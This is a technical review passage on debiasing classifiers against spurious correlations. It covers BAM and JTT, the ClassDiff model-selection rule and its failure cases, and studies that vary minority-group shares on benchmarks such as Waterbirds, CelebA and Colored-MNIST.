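Training length can change results even more than tuning. On the original Waterbirds with standard regularization, Sagawa and colleagues found that ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 6.7% after one pass through the data to 60.0% after 300 passes, while group DRO's fell from 86.0% to 76.9%. If training length changes with dataset size across a series, one method could therefore look better and another worse for reasons unrelated to imbalance.

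Fixing the number of passes does not solve this for JTT and BAM, because their second stage copies the misclassified images. For example, with minority groups of 200, the Controlled-Waterbirds training set has 280 minority and 2,520 majority images. If the first stage misclassifies exactly the minority images and the upweight factor is 100, one second-stage pass covers 280 × 100 + 2,520 = 30,520 images. With minority groups of 800, it covers 114,520. The same number of passes would therefore give the second network 3.75 times as many updates, although the training set is only 30% larger.

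A fairer approach is to give every setting the same maximum number of updates and measure validation accuracy at the same intervals. This gives every setting the same number of checkpoints to choose from. Repeating the smallest and largest settings with the same number of passes over the data is still a useful check.

### Reporting every group

Results should include the accuracy and number of test images for each of the four groups. Readers can then calculate an average with any weights and see whether the worst group changes between settings. A switch in which group is worst could make smooth changes in each group's accuracy look like a sudden change in worst-group accuracy.

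Publishing the prediction for each test image makes comparisons between classifiers more precise. Suppose two classifiers score 82% and 88% on the same 150 images of waterbirds over land. If the scores are treated as independent, the 6-point difference has a standard error of 4.1 points. If the predictions show that 15 images were classified correctly only by the better classifier and 6 only by the other, the standard error falls to 3.0 points, because both were right or both were wrong on the remaining 129 images, which don't affect the difference.

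## How bias amplification was tested across imbalance ratios

BAM, short for bias amplification, makes the first network of a two-stage method rely more on the spurious attribute, so that its mistakes are a more reliable sign of which examples belong to minority groups. Li and colleagues also proposed ClassDiff, a rule for choosing when to stop training if there are no group labels. They used their controlled datasets mainly to test this rule, in 108 training runs covering 14 combinations of group sizes.

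### How BAM trains a classifier

JTT has to stop its first network early, before the network fits the minority images. BAM makes those images harder for the network to fit. In stage 1, each training image i has its own auxiliary variable bᵢ, a list of numbers with one entry per class, all starting at zero. A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. BAM adds a multiple of bᵢ to these scores and minimizes

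R₁(θ, B) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ) + λbᵢ, yᵢ)

over both the network's weights θ and the collection B of all auxiliary variables. The auxiliary coefficient λ sets their strength. When λ is 0, stage 1 is ordinary training (ERM).

An auxiliary variable can lower the loss on its own image only. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, one step of gradient descent raises the auxiliary contribution to the correct class's score by an amount proportional to

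λ²(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the current scores assign to the correct class. This amount is 90 times larger for an image with p = 0.10 than for one with p = 0.99. Landbirds over land soon reach a high p because the network learns the background early, so their auxiliary variables stay small. A landbird over water keeps a low p for longer, which gives its auxiliary variable time to fit the label. Once the loss on that image is low, the network has little left to learn from it.

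Li and colleagues credit the technique to Hu, Li and Yu, who introduced it in 2020 for training on incorrectly labelled data. Mislabelled images are also hard to fit, so BAM could wrongly treat them like minority images and give them more weight in stage 2.

At the end of stage 1, BAM discards the auxiliary variables and runs the network alone on the training images. The ones it gets wrong form the error set E. How many of them belong to minority groups depends partly on the minority share s, as a formula by Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, shows. Suppose the first network predicts the class that matches the background, except in a fraction e of the images in every group. The proportion of minority images in the error set is then

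(1 − e)s / [(1 − e)s + e(1 − s)].

At e = 0.02, this is 72% for the original Waterbirds share of 0.05, 84% for a share of 0.10 and 96% for a share of 0.31. More minority images would therefore give a cleaner error set if the first network stayed equally biased. But they probably also make it less biased, and at e = 0.20 the figure for a share of 0.31 drops to 64%. The formula alone doesn't determine whether BAM works better or worse as the groups become more equal in size.

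Stage 2 minimizes

R₂(θ) = μ Σ ℓ(f(x; θ), y) over images in E + Σ ℓ(f(x; θ), y) over all other images.

The upweight factor μ works as in JTT, by repeating the images in E. But JTT trains a new network on the enlarged dataset, while BAM continues training the network from stage 1.

### Benchmark results and ablations

Li and colleagues published BAM in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. They ran BAM and JTT with three random seeds on each of the four standard benchmarks and took the ERM results from earlier work. They chose settings and stopping points in two ways, by worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels, and by ClassDiff, which does not. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent for both.

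| Benchmark | ERM | JTT, group labels | BAM, group labels | JTT, ClassDiff | BAM, ClassDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.8 | 89.2 | 87.1 | 89.1 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 78.7 | 83.5 | 75.4 | 80.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 68.1 | 71.2 | 66.5 | 70.8 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 77.7 | 79.3 | 77.7 | 79.3 |

BAM beats JTT by 1.6 to 4.8 points when both use group labels. The smallest gain, on CivilComments, is less than the standard deviation across seeds for either method (2.7 points for BAM and 1.7 for JTT). BAM also has an extra setting to tune, λ, which may have given it more chances to find a good combination.

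Replacing group labels with ClassDiff barely lowers BAM's performance on three benchmarks but lowers it by 3.4 points on CelebA. The standard deviation on CelebA also rises from 0.9 to 3.3 points.

Li and colleagues then varied BAM's settings on Waterbirds. The best worst-group accuracy was 87.1% with λ at 0. Eight values of λ from 0.5 to 100 gave between 88.6% and 90.2%. The auxiliary variables seem to add 1.5 to 3 points, but all eight comparisons share one baseline, so if the result at λ = 0 was low by chance, every gain is inflated.

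The auxiliary variables matter more when stage 1 is long. The next table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for selected values of λ and three lengths of stage 1, measured in passes through the training data.

| λ | 80 passes | 100 passes | 120 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.2% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| 20 | 84.7% | 81.8% | 77.2% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 88.2% | 86.9% |
| 70 | 88.8% | 88.8% | 88.5% |

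Without auxiliary variables, accuracy falls by 13.3 points between 80 and 120 passes, probably because the first network fits more of the minority images, so fewer of them enter the error set. At λ = 70, accuracy falls by only 0.3 points. The smaller drop is useful because JTT depends heavily on stopping its first stage at the right point.

The upweight factor μ needs to be large enough for good worst-group accuracy, which was 80.1% at μ = 20 and stayed between 88.4% and 90.1% for all values from 70 to 180. Li and colleagues also compared continuing to train the same network in stage 2 with training a new one on the same error set. Averaged over three seeds, continuing gave better worst-group accuracy at all 11 lengths of stage 1 they tried, from 10 to 120 passes.

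### The ClassDiff stopping rule

ClassDiff is the average difference in validation accuracy between pairs of classes. For C classes,

ClassDiff = [2 / (C(C − 1))] · Σ |Acc(i) − Acc(j)|, summed over all pairs i < j.

With two classes, it is simply the absolute difference between their accuracies. Training stops at the checkpoint where ClassDiff is lowest.

Li and colleagues justify the rule with a short proof that if the accuracies of any two groups differ by at most ε, then ClassDiff is at most ε:

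1. Let L be the lowest group accuracy. Every group accuracy then lies between L and L + ε.
2. The accuracy of a class is a weighted average of the accuracies of its groups, with weights equal to their shares of the class in the validation set. An average cannot fall outside the range of the numbers it combines, so every class accuracy also lies between L and L + ε.
3. Two numbers in that range differ by at most ε, so every term |Acc(i) − Acc(j)| is at most ε.
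4. ClassDiff is the average of these terms, so it is also at most ε.

The proof holds for any group sizes, even when the minority share differs between classes. For example, suppose a classifier is right on 92% of majority waterbirds, 88% of minority waterbirds, 91% of majority landbirds and 90% of minority landbirds. The largest difference between groups is 4 points. If minority images make up a tenth of each class, the class accuracies are 91.6% and 90.9%, so ClassDiff is 0.7 points.

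A low ClassDiff does not imply that group accuracies are similar or that any of them is high. For example, a classifier that guesses between two classes at random has an expected accuracy of 50% in every group, and therefore in each class. Li and colleagues describe a low ClassDiff as a necessary condition for small differences between groups and call the rule a heuristic. The rule's success depends on which classifiers appear during training, so they tested it experimentally.

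### The 108 controlled runs

The controlled experiments all use BAM with λ = 50. On Controlled-Waterbirds, stage 1 always lasts 100 passes, while on CIFAR10-MNIST its length T varies.

| Scenario | Group-size settings | Values tried | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled-Waterbirds, equal classes, minority size varies | 4 | μ = 70, 100, 120 | 12 |
| Controlled-Waterbirds, class imbalance ratio varies | 3 | μ = 10, 50, 70, 100, 120, 150 | 18 |
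| Controlled-Waterbirds, classes and groups both unequal | 1 | μ = 10, 50, 70, 100, 120, 150 | 6 |
| CIFAR10-MNIST, equal classes, minority size varies | 3 | T = 5, 10, 25 and μ = 5, 10, 20, 50 | 36 |
| CIFAR10-MNIST, class imbalance ratio varies | 3 | T = 5, 10, 25 and μ = 5, 10, 20, 50 | 36 |
| Total | 14 | | 108 |

Li and colleagues compared ClassDiff with worst-group accuracy as stage 2 of each run progressed. They report that in every run, worst-group accuracy tended to be higher when ClassDiff was lower.

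They published only a sample of the curves. To avoid picking favourable ones, they sorted the runs by dataset and training settings, fixed the random seed at 0 and drew five runs per scenario. That would make 25 runs, but the figure captions describe only 20. Five are for each Controlled-Waterbirds scenario and five are for CIFAR10-MNIST as a whole. If the captions are right, at least one of the six CIFAR10-MNIST settings has no published curve.

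The 108 runs don't include Colored-MNIST. One passage in the paper lists it among the datasets used to test ClassDiff, but the training details describe it as a toy dataset used only for visualizations. Li and colleagues trained a small network on 10,000 coloured digits for four passes, with λ = 20, and plotted the auxiliary variables it learned. The minority and majority groups moved further apart as stage 1 progressed. They saw the same pattern on Controlled-Waterbirds with minority groups of 200, and on the original Waterbirds, where minority images tended to have larger positive values for their own class and negative values for the other. This supports their account of how stage 1 works, but every published plot of a controlled dataset uses a group imbalance ratio of about 0.1, so the plots can't show whether the separation depends on the ratio.

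The 108 runs are only partly independent, because they come from 14 datasets and runs on the same dataset differ only in μ or T. All of them use one debiasing method. A negative relation between ClassDiff and worst-group accuracy over a whole run is also not enough to support a stopping rule, because the checkpoint with the lowest ClassDiff could still have poor worst-group accuracy. A direct test would measure the gap in worst-group accuracy between the selected checkpoint and the best one in the same run. The benchmark results give a rough estimate of this gap, up to 3.4 points for BAM, but Li and colleagues don't report it for the controlled datasets.

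The experiments also can't show how the imbalance ratio affects debiasing. Li and colleagues don't tabulate worst-group accuracy by ratio, run ERM or JTT on the same settings, or repeat runs with different seeds. Without ERM results, a reader couldn't tell whether higher accuracy at a milder ratio came from BAM or from an easier dataset.

The choice of μ would complicate such a comparison even if they had reported the accuracies. Suppose stage 1 misclassifies exactly the minority images, and each majority group has 1,800 images. The two backgrounds would become equally common within each class at μ = 9 for minority groups of 200, and at μ = 2.25 for minority groups of 800. The smallest μ they tried in this series was 70, which would make minority images outnumber majority images by about 8 to 1 in the first dataset and 31 to 1 in the second. Stage 2 would therefore train on a reversed correlation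 between background and class, and the reversal would be much stronger in the dataset that was originally less imbalanced.

### When ClassDiff misses a failing group

ClassDiff compares classes, so it can miss a failure that affects both classes equally. The two hypothetical checkpoints below come from a dataset in which minority images make up 10% of each class.

| | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint |
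|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds over water | 99% | 93% |
| Waterbirds over land | 40% | 90% |
| Landbirds over water | 40% | 88% |
| Landbirds over land | 99% | 91% |
| Accuracy on waterbirds | 93.1% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy on landbirds | 93.1% | 90.7% |
| ClassDiff | 0 points | 2.0 points |
| Worst-group accuracy | 40% | 88% |

At the first checkpoint, each class's accuracy is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 40% = 93.1%. Selecting by ClassDiff would pick this checkpoint, although the second is more than twice as accurate on the worst group.

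A general formula shows when the rule can work. Let M be the majority accuracy in a class, s the minority share in the validation set and G the gap between majority and minority accuracy. The class accuracy is M − sG, so for two classes

ClassDiff = |(M₁ − M₂) − (s₁G₁ − s₂G₂)|.

If both classes have the same majority accuracy, the same minority share and the same gap between majority and minority accuracy, ClassDiff is zero, however large the gap is. ClassDiff can reveal reliance on the background only if the classes differ in at least one of these quantities and the differences don't offset each other.

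A classifier that uses only the background has M = 100% and G = 100 points in both classes, so its ClassDiff is the difference between the two minority shares. These shares are equal in 13 of the 14 controlled settings, assuming that the group sizes Li and colleagues don't state follow the same split as the other class. In those settings, ClassDiff would be zero even though the classifier's worst-group accuracy is also zero. ClassDiff would be nonzero, at about 20 points, only in the mixed Controlled-Waterbirds setting, where the minority shares are 25% for waterbirds and 5% for landbirds.

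Li and colleagues still found a negative relation in every run, which suggests that real networks rarely fail so symmetrically. Ye and colleagues, for example, coloured the digits 1 and 8 so that about 95% of the training images in each class had the colour of their class. Although the two minority shares were nearly equal, an ERM network correctly classified 82.8% of the 1s in the unusual colour but only 3.7% of the 8s in the unusual colour. With a validation set that had the training proportions, these accuracies would give a ClassDiff of about 4.5 points. After debiasing, the two minority accuracies were 97.8% and 84.6%, and ClassDiff would be about 1.3 points, so the rule would select the better model in this case.

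Class imbalance can create a similar asymmetry. Most CelebA faces are not blond, so a network that predicts "not blond" too often will make most of its mistakes on blond faces, including those of blond men, the smallest group. Reducing those mistakes both lowers ClassDiff and raises worst-group accuracy. A lower ClassDiff may then partly reflect a correction for class imbalance rather than less reliance on the spurious attribute.

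Waterbirds is closer to the symmetrical case. The ERM classifier that Liu and colleagues trained for the JTT paper was about 73% accurate on both minority groups. When each class has equal numbers of both backgrounds, as in the test set, its accuracy is about 86.3% on landbirds and 84.5% on waterbirds. ClassDiff is less than 2 points, although the classifier mislabels more than a quarter of the images in each minority group.

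Even an asymmetrical failure can be hard to detect when the minority share is small. At a share of 0.10, raising minority accuracy in one class by 10 points changes ClassDiff by only 1 point. The Controlled-Waterbirds setting with groups of 1,800 and 200 in each class has 300 validation images per class. At 93% accuracy, the difference in accuracy between two such classes has a standard error of about 2 points. Checkpoints from one run share these images, and so some of this error, but the error can still shift the point at which ClassDiff is lowest.

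Li and colleagues say that ClassDiff tracks worst-group accuracy as long as it doesn't fluctuate around the same value. They also warn that on Waterbirds, ClassDiff can fluctuate abnormally after the first 30 passes of training, when the model is clearly not learning anything useful, so they ignore a checkpoint if ClassDiff has changed by more than 10 percentage points since the previous one.

This filter removes sudden jumps but not every misleading minimum. If a network first favours waterbirds and later landbirds, the difference between the class accuracies changes sign. ClassDiff can be close to zero at that moment regardless of the minority accuracies, and a gradual change would pass the filter.

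### Other selection rules without group labels

Yang and colleagues compared 14 selection rules with an ideal rule that uses the test set. One of the 14 was ClassDiff, which they called minimum class accuracy difference. The table gives the average shortfall in worst-group accuracy, in points, for six datasets and for all 12.

| Dataset | Classes | Highest worst-class accuracy | Lowest ClassDiff | Highest average accuracy |
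|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| CelebA | 2 | 5.0 | 6.1 | 18.6 |
| CivilComments | 2 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 13.7 |
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | 2 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 8.2 |
| MultiNLI | 3 | 1.9 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| NICO++ (photographs) | 60 | 5.3 | 27.2 | 7.1 |
| Average over all 12 | | 2.4 | 5.5 | 10.2 |

Worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the classes, did better than ClassDiff on 11 of the 12 datasets. Much of the difference between their average shortfalls comes from NICO++. Without that dataset, the average shortfall is 2.1 points for worst-class accuracy and 3.5 for ClassDiff.

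ClassDiff did worse than average accuracy did on all four datasets with more than two classes, probably because it measures only whether the model is equally accurate on each class. A poorly trained model can therefore score well if it is about equally inaccurate on all of them. Worst-class accuracy avoids this problem because it is high only when the model is accurate on every class. The controlled datasets of Li and colleagues all have two classes, so they couldn't have revealed this weakness.

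However, both rules fail on the counterexample. The first checkpoint has a worst-class accuracy of 93.1% and the second 90.7%, so selecting by worst-class accuracy would also favor the first, which fails on 60% of its minority images. The same limitation applies to the selection procedure of Ye and colleagues, who used worst-class accuracy in 2025 for comparisons without group labels.

A more balanced validation set would help here. In 2026, Jo and colleagues tested a version of their reweighting method that uses average validation accuracy and no group labels. They concluded that this can work when the validation set is representative of the test set. If half of each class had the unusual background, the first checkpoint in the counterexample would average 69.5% and the second 90.5%, so choosing by average accuracy would select the better one.

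*Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports a less favourable result for selection without group labels. In all five paired runs, the selection rule picked the same setting as minimizing validation loss. Compared with a matched continuation of training, the selected models' average accuracy was 2.1 points higher, but their worst-group accuracy was 12.6 points lower.

*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) instead uses a deliberately biased classifier to look for likely minority images within each class. It divides each class in the validation set by that classifier's predictions, then scores a new model by its average or lowest accuracy over the resulting parts. BAM already produces a biased classifier in stage 1, so it could use the same rule without training another network.

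Suppose the biased classifier follows the background on 98% of the images in every group. In the counterexample, about 84% of the images it gets wrong would be minority images. On the images it gets wrong, the first checkpoint would be about 49% accurate in both classes, and the second would be about 90% accurate for waterbirds and 88% for landbirds. Selecting checkpoints by the lower of their two class accuracies would avoid the failing classifier. But with 300 validation images per class, the biased classifier would get only about 35 wrong in each class, so these accuracies would be noisy.

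In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) use a related rule to select models. They use an ERM model's predictions to search for a way to divide the validation images into two sets, called environments, in which the relation between features and labels differs. They then split each environment by class and select the model with the highest accuracy on the worst part. On datasets with spurious correlations, the share of minority images in a class differed by an average of 28.7 percentage points between the two environments. The division doesn't recover the true groups, but it can reveal differences in minority accuracy that class averages hide.

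Garg and colleagues tested another version in 2026. Their classifier uses branches to separate easy images from hard ones within each class. They group validation images by the branch the model assigns them to and use the lowest group accuracy to decide how many levels of branches to keep. They report that this measure closely tracked true worst-group accuracy across their benchmarks, which include Waterbirds, CelebA and a coloured version of MNIST.

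## What other experiments that vary imbalance ratios have found

Li and colleagues varied the group sizes but did not run ordinary training (ERM) on the same datasets. Other researchers have compared several methods, including ERM, over a range of minority shares. The image studies from 2020 and 2022 report balanced accuracy and minority accuracy, but not worst-group accuracy. Balanced accuracy is measured on a test set where the spurious attribute is uncorrelated with the label, and minority accuracy is measured only on the minority images. Minority accuracy is an average over groups, so worst-group accuracy can't be higher and is usually lower.

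### Lowering the minority share at a fixed total

Nam and colleagues designed their 2020 method, Learning from Failure (LfF), for datasets with very few minority images. It trains two networks at once. The first uses a loss whose gradient is the usual one multiplied by p^q, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class and q is a setting between 0 and 1. Images it already classifies confidently count more, so it comes to rely on the spurious attribute. The second network trains on the same images with the weight

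w = L₁ / (L₁ + L₂),

where L₁ and L₂ are the losses of the first and second networks on an image. An image that only the first network finds hard gets a weight close to 1.

The paper compares LfF with ERM and group DRO on the ten-colour version of Colored-MNIST and on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where each class of object usually appears with one kind of image corruption. The experiments lower the minority share from 0.05 to 0.005. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent, using the first of the paper's two versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10.

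| Minority share | Colored-MNIST, ERM | Colored-MNIST, group DRO | Colored-MNIST, LfF | Corrupted CIFAR-10, ERM | Corrupted CIFAR-10, group DRO | Corrupted CIFAR-10, LfF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 77.6 | 84.5 | 85.4 | 45.2 | 53.2 | 60.0 |
| 0.02 | 62.3 | 76.3 | 80.5 | 30.2 | 40.2 | 49.4 |
| 0.01 | 50.3 | 71.3 | 74.0 | 22.7 | 32.1 | 41.4 |
| 0.005 | 35.3 | 59.7 | 63.4 | 17.9 | 29.3 | 31.7 |

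On Colored-MNIST, LfF's accuracy gain over ERM grows from 8 to 28 points as the share of minority images falls from 0.05 to 0.005. Much of that growth occurs because ERM loses more accuracy, which leaves more to recover. ERM reaches 96.4% when colour and digit are uncorrelated in the training data. The correlation lowers that by 19 points at a share of 0.05 and by 61 points at 0.005, and LfF recovers 41% and 46% of the loss, respectively. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the fraction recovered falls from 42% to 22% as minority images become rarer, and the gain in points is largest at a share of 0.02.

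The gains come with lower accuracy on the majority groups. In the Colored-MNIST test set, a tenth of the images have the colour that usually goes with their digit, so majority accuracy can be calculated from the balanced and minority accuracies. At a share of 0.05, it fell from about 99.8% under ERM to 82% under LfF. LfF's second network was therefore slightly less accurate on majority images than on minority ones.

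Most debiasing studies before 2022 tested minority shares no higher than 0.05. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, extended the range to 0.20 and compared nine methods, running each five times. They kept each dataset's size fixed, at about 45,000 images for Colored-MNIST, 18,000 for BFFHQ and 4,795 for a rebuilt version of Waterbirds. BFFHQ contains photographs of faces labelled as young or old, with gender as the spurious attribute. They tested Waterbirds with 24, 48, 96, 240 and 959 minority images.

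The next table gives their minority accuracies in percent for ERM and LfF.

| Minority share | Colored-MNIST, ERM | Colored-MNIST, LfF | BFFHQ, ERM | BFFHQ, LfF | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, LfF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 27.0 | 59.1 | 48.8 | 52.5 | 37.2 | 56.0 |
| 0.01 | 44.1 | 74.9 | 57.3 | 60.7 | 37.9 | 62.2 |
| 0.02 | 63.1 | 81.6 | 64.3 | 67.5 | 47.5 | 75.7 |
| 0.05 | 79.5 | 85.4 | 80.3 | 69.4 | 55.9 | 67.8 |
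| 0.20 | 92.0 | 90.0 | 92.9 | 81.4 | 69.5 | 72.0 |

ERM improves steadily as the minority share rises, and LfF loses its advantage or falls behind ERM on two of the three datasets. On BFFHQ, LfF is already 11 points worse than ERM at a share of 0.05. The imbalance still mattered at a share of 0.20, since ERM was 5 to 20 points less accurate on minority images than on majority ones.

On Waterbirds, LfF had higher minority accuracy than ERM at every share but lower balanced accuracy. At a share of 0.02, its majority accuracy was about 56%, compared with 90% for ERM. LfF had overcorrected, making majority images harder for it to classify than minority images.

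### Problems with the rebuilt Waterbirds series

Lee and colleagues chose settings and stopping points by the harmonic mean of majority accuracy a and minority accuracy b on the validation set, 2ab / (a + b). This mean is low if either accuracy is low, so a model can't score well by ignoring the minority images. But the validation set had the same minority share as the training set, so for Waterbirds it held 6 minority images at a share of 0.005 and 240 at 0.20. With six images, one more correct answer raises the measured minority accuracy by almost 17 percentage points.

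This probably explains some of the erratic results. BiasEnsemble, which amplifies the bias of its first network as BAM does, had a minority accuracy of 64.7% at a share of 0.01, 29.8% at 0.02 and 52.9% at 0.05. A smooth effect of the share would not produce that pattern. Even ERM had a standard deviation between runs of 16.7 points at the lowest share, compared with 1.2 points at the highest.

The selection rule also matters less as the minority share grows. Averaged over the nine methods, selecting models by the harmonic mean instead of average accuracy raised minority accuracy on Waterbirds by 19 points at a minority share of 0.005 but only 5 points at 0.20. On Colored-MNIST, the benefit fell from 11 points to almost nothing. A series that selects models by average accuracy will therefore exaggerate the effect of the minority share.

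Balanced accuracy can also hide a classifier that gives every image the same label. A method called Softcon scored between 77.7% and 78.0% at every share, so imbalance appeared to have no effect on it. In the original Waterbirds test set, 77.8% of the birds are landbirds. If the rebuilt test set has a similar mix, a classifier that always answered "landbird" would get about the same score, with a worst-group accuracy of zero. Its minority accuracy would also be close to 78%, as Softcon's was at shares of 0.005 and 0.05. The published results don't report accuracy by class, so they can't confirm that Softcon did this.

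ERM reached only 79.2% balanced accuracy at a share of 0.20, partly because the network started from random weights instead of the usual pretrained ones. In this series, imbalance harmed a network learning to recognize birds from 4,795 images, but the effect may differ in size for pretrained networks.

### A 2026 series without baselines

Jo and colleagues reported worst-group accuracy directly in 2026. They lowered the minority share in a two-colour version of Colored-MNIST with correct labels, keeping their other settings fixed.

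| Minority share | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 98.4% | 98.0% | 97.3% | 95.1% |

The decline of 3.3 points is far smaller than any in the older studies, but the only method tested was the paper's own, POTER, with no baseline at any share. Accuracy may be high partly because the task is easy. In the ten-colour version used by Lee and colleagues, ERM had a minority accuracy of 92% at a share of 0.20 with a small network and no pretraining, while POTER used a pretrained ResNet-50.

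POTER also used many minority images outside the training set. It gives more weight to training images whose features match those of minority images in the validation set, then trains once on the weighted data. The validation set had 10,000 images with the colours balanced in each class, so about 5,000 were minority images. At a minority share of 0.01, only 300 of the 30,000 training images were. The series therefore measures the effect of having few minority images in training when many labelled ones are available for setting the weights.

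### Swapping the label and the spurious attribute

Imbalance harms a classifier only if the classifier uses the spurious attribute. Nam and colleagues tested this in 2020 on Colored-MNIST with a minority share of 0.01. They trained one network to identify the digit, with colour as the spurious attribute, and another with these roles swapped. Both tasks used the same pairing of digits and colours and the same group sizes.

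| Label | Spurious attribute | Balanced accuracy, correlated training data | Balanced accuracy, uncorrelated training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100% |
| Object | Corruption | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| Corruption | Object | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The same ratio lowered accuracy by 46 points in one direction and by almost nothing in the other. They conclude that a correlation does harm only when the spurious attribute is easier to learn than the label. The last column supports this, because without any correlation the networks classified colours and corruptions more accurately than digits and objects.

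Their training curves also differ between the two directions. When colour was spurious, the loss on majority images soon fell close to zero, while the loss on minority images rose before falling. When the digit was spurious, the two curves were almost indistinguishable. JTT, LfF and BAM all depend on an early difference in loss to find minority images, so they should have little signal to use when the label is the easier feature.

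This experiment has only two levels of relative difficulty per dataset, so it can't show how the effect of the minority share changes as the two features become closer in difficulty. Adding colour noise to the ten-colour Colored-MNIST at each minority share could test that.

The model affects which features are easy to learn. Lee and colleagues varied LfF's first network on BFFHQ and kept a ResNet-18 as the second. The results match those of their series at a minority share of 0.01.

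| First network | Majority minus minority validation accuracy, first network | Balanced test accuracy, second network | Minority test accuracy, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network | 39.3 points | 80.5% | 66.6% |
| Four convolutional layers | 37.5 points | 80.8% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 25.5 points | 73.4% | 60.7% |

ERM had a balanced accuracy of 78.1% in this setting, so LfF was better than ERM with either of the small first networks and worse with the large one, on the same training data. A small network seems to detect minority images better because it learns fewer of them.

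### Varying the minority share in the retraining set

Last-layer retraining lets researchers change the balance of the data used to fit the final layer without changing the features. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) did this on the four standard benchmarks. They started with a retraining set whose groups were equal in size, then replaced part of the worst group with other examples from the same class, keeping the total and the class sizes fixed.

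For CelebA, the balanced set had 92 images in each group. When 25% of the images in the worst group (blond men) remained, the set had 23 blond men, 161 blond women, and 92 each of non-blond men and women. If a fraction f of the worst group remains, the minority share in its class is f / 2 and the group imbalance ratio is f / (2 − f). At 25%, the share is 0.125 and the ratio is 1/7.

Averaged over the benchmarks, this quarter of the worst-group data gave 67% of the largest improvement over ERM. The first few minority examples in the retraining set therefore seem to matter most. But the improvement also includes the effect of equalizing the classes, since the ERM baseline was trained on unequal classes. On Waterbirds, results with less than 20% of the worst-group data were inconsistent because fewer than ten worst-group images remained.

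Jo and colleagues (2026) report a seemingly similar result for a different use of held-out data. On Waterbirds, POTER calculates its weights from 599 minority images in the validation set. Cutting these to about 60 lowered worst-group accuracy only from 90.9% to 89.8%.

In 2025, Hill and colleagues trained a network and then retrained its last layer on separate data, using group imbalance ratios of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 in each stage. They held the amount of data in each stage fixed and kept the classes equal in size. For comparison, they trained a model with ERM on the data from both stages together.

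Retraining on held-out data helped only when that data was better balanced than the first-stage data, and it made the result worse when the held-out data had a lower group imbalance ratio.

They also measured the correlation between worst-group accuracy after retraining and worst-group accuracy with ERM, separately for each ratio in the retraining set. The average correlation was 0.997 on CivilComments, 0.93 on Waterbirds, 0.80 on MultiNLI and 0.74 on CelebA. Each value appears to come from only five first-stage ratios. With five points, two unrelated quantities would have a correlation stronger than 0.8 in either direction about one time in ten. If that reading is right, the high values on Waterbirds and CivilComments mean that the first-stage balance still affected accuracy after retraining, so a balanced retraining set didn't fully make up for imbalance in the data used to learn the features.

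On MultiNLI, an exception to the general trend, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues cite later work that found the best balance for MultiNLI gives the majority groups more than an equal share.

### Balancing the classes

LaBonte and colleagues also separated class balance from group balance. They took networks trained on class-balanced batches and retrained the last layer on half of the validation set in three ways: sampling examples without balancing, sampling each class equally often, and sampling each group equally often. All three used the same features and pool of examples. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

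| Benchmark | Class imbalance ratio in the validation set | No balancing | Class balancing | Group balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3.5 | 88.0 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| CelebA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 |
| CivilComments | 7.9 | 57.6 | 80.4 | 81.8 |
| MultiNLI | 1.0 | 64.6 | 64.7 | 70.8 |

Class balancing made no difference on MultiNLI, where the classes were already equal, but raised accuracy by 32 points on CelebA and 23 on CivilComments. Group balancing then added nothing on Waterbirds, whose validation set already has equal numbers of each background within each class. It added 13 points on CelebA and 6 on MultiNLI, where some minority groups are very small. Only the sampling changes within a benchmark, so these comparisons are better evidence that class and group balancing have separate effects than comparisons between benchmarks would be.

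Class balancing is less reliable when the whole network trains on the balanced data. *The Group Robustness Is in the Details*, a 2024 paper by LaBonte, Hill and others, compared subsampling with upsampling, which draws examples from the smaller class more often, and upweighting, which multiplies the loss on those examples by the class imbalance ratio. Upsampling and upweighting are equivalent on average. As Hill and colleagues summarize the results, subsampling can greatly reduce worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, while upsampling and upweighting can do the same on CelebA and CivilComments, where accuracy declines during training. In 2025, they found the same decline on those two benchmarks when they upsampled or upweighted groups instead of classes.

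They attribute the harm to how the network trains, since retraining only the last layer on class-balanced data doesn't cause it. On the two image benchmarks, their last-layer results were similar for ResNet-50 and Swin-Tiny, a transformer of about the same size.

The stopping point matters when performance declines during training. On CelebA, Idrissi and colleagues reached 82.9% with class reweighting when they used group labels to decide when to stop. LaBonte and colleagues used a similar form of sampling without early stopping and reached 66.3%. Other settings also differed, but stopping late may explain part of the gap. On CivilComments, their class-balanced training scored 60.2%, slightly below the 63.8% of ordinary ERM, although the ERM runs varied by 6 points.

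Subsampling has a different weakness, which depends on which class contains the smallest group. In CelebA, the rare blond men belong to the smaller class, so subsampling the classes keeps all 1,387 of them. In Waterbirds, it cuts the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113, leaving about 56 over water instead of 184. The correlation with the background is as strong as before, but fewer images go against it.

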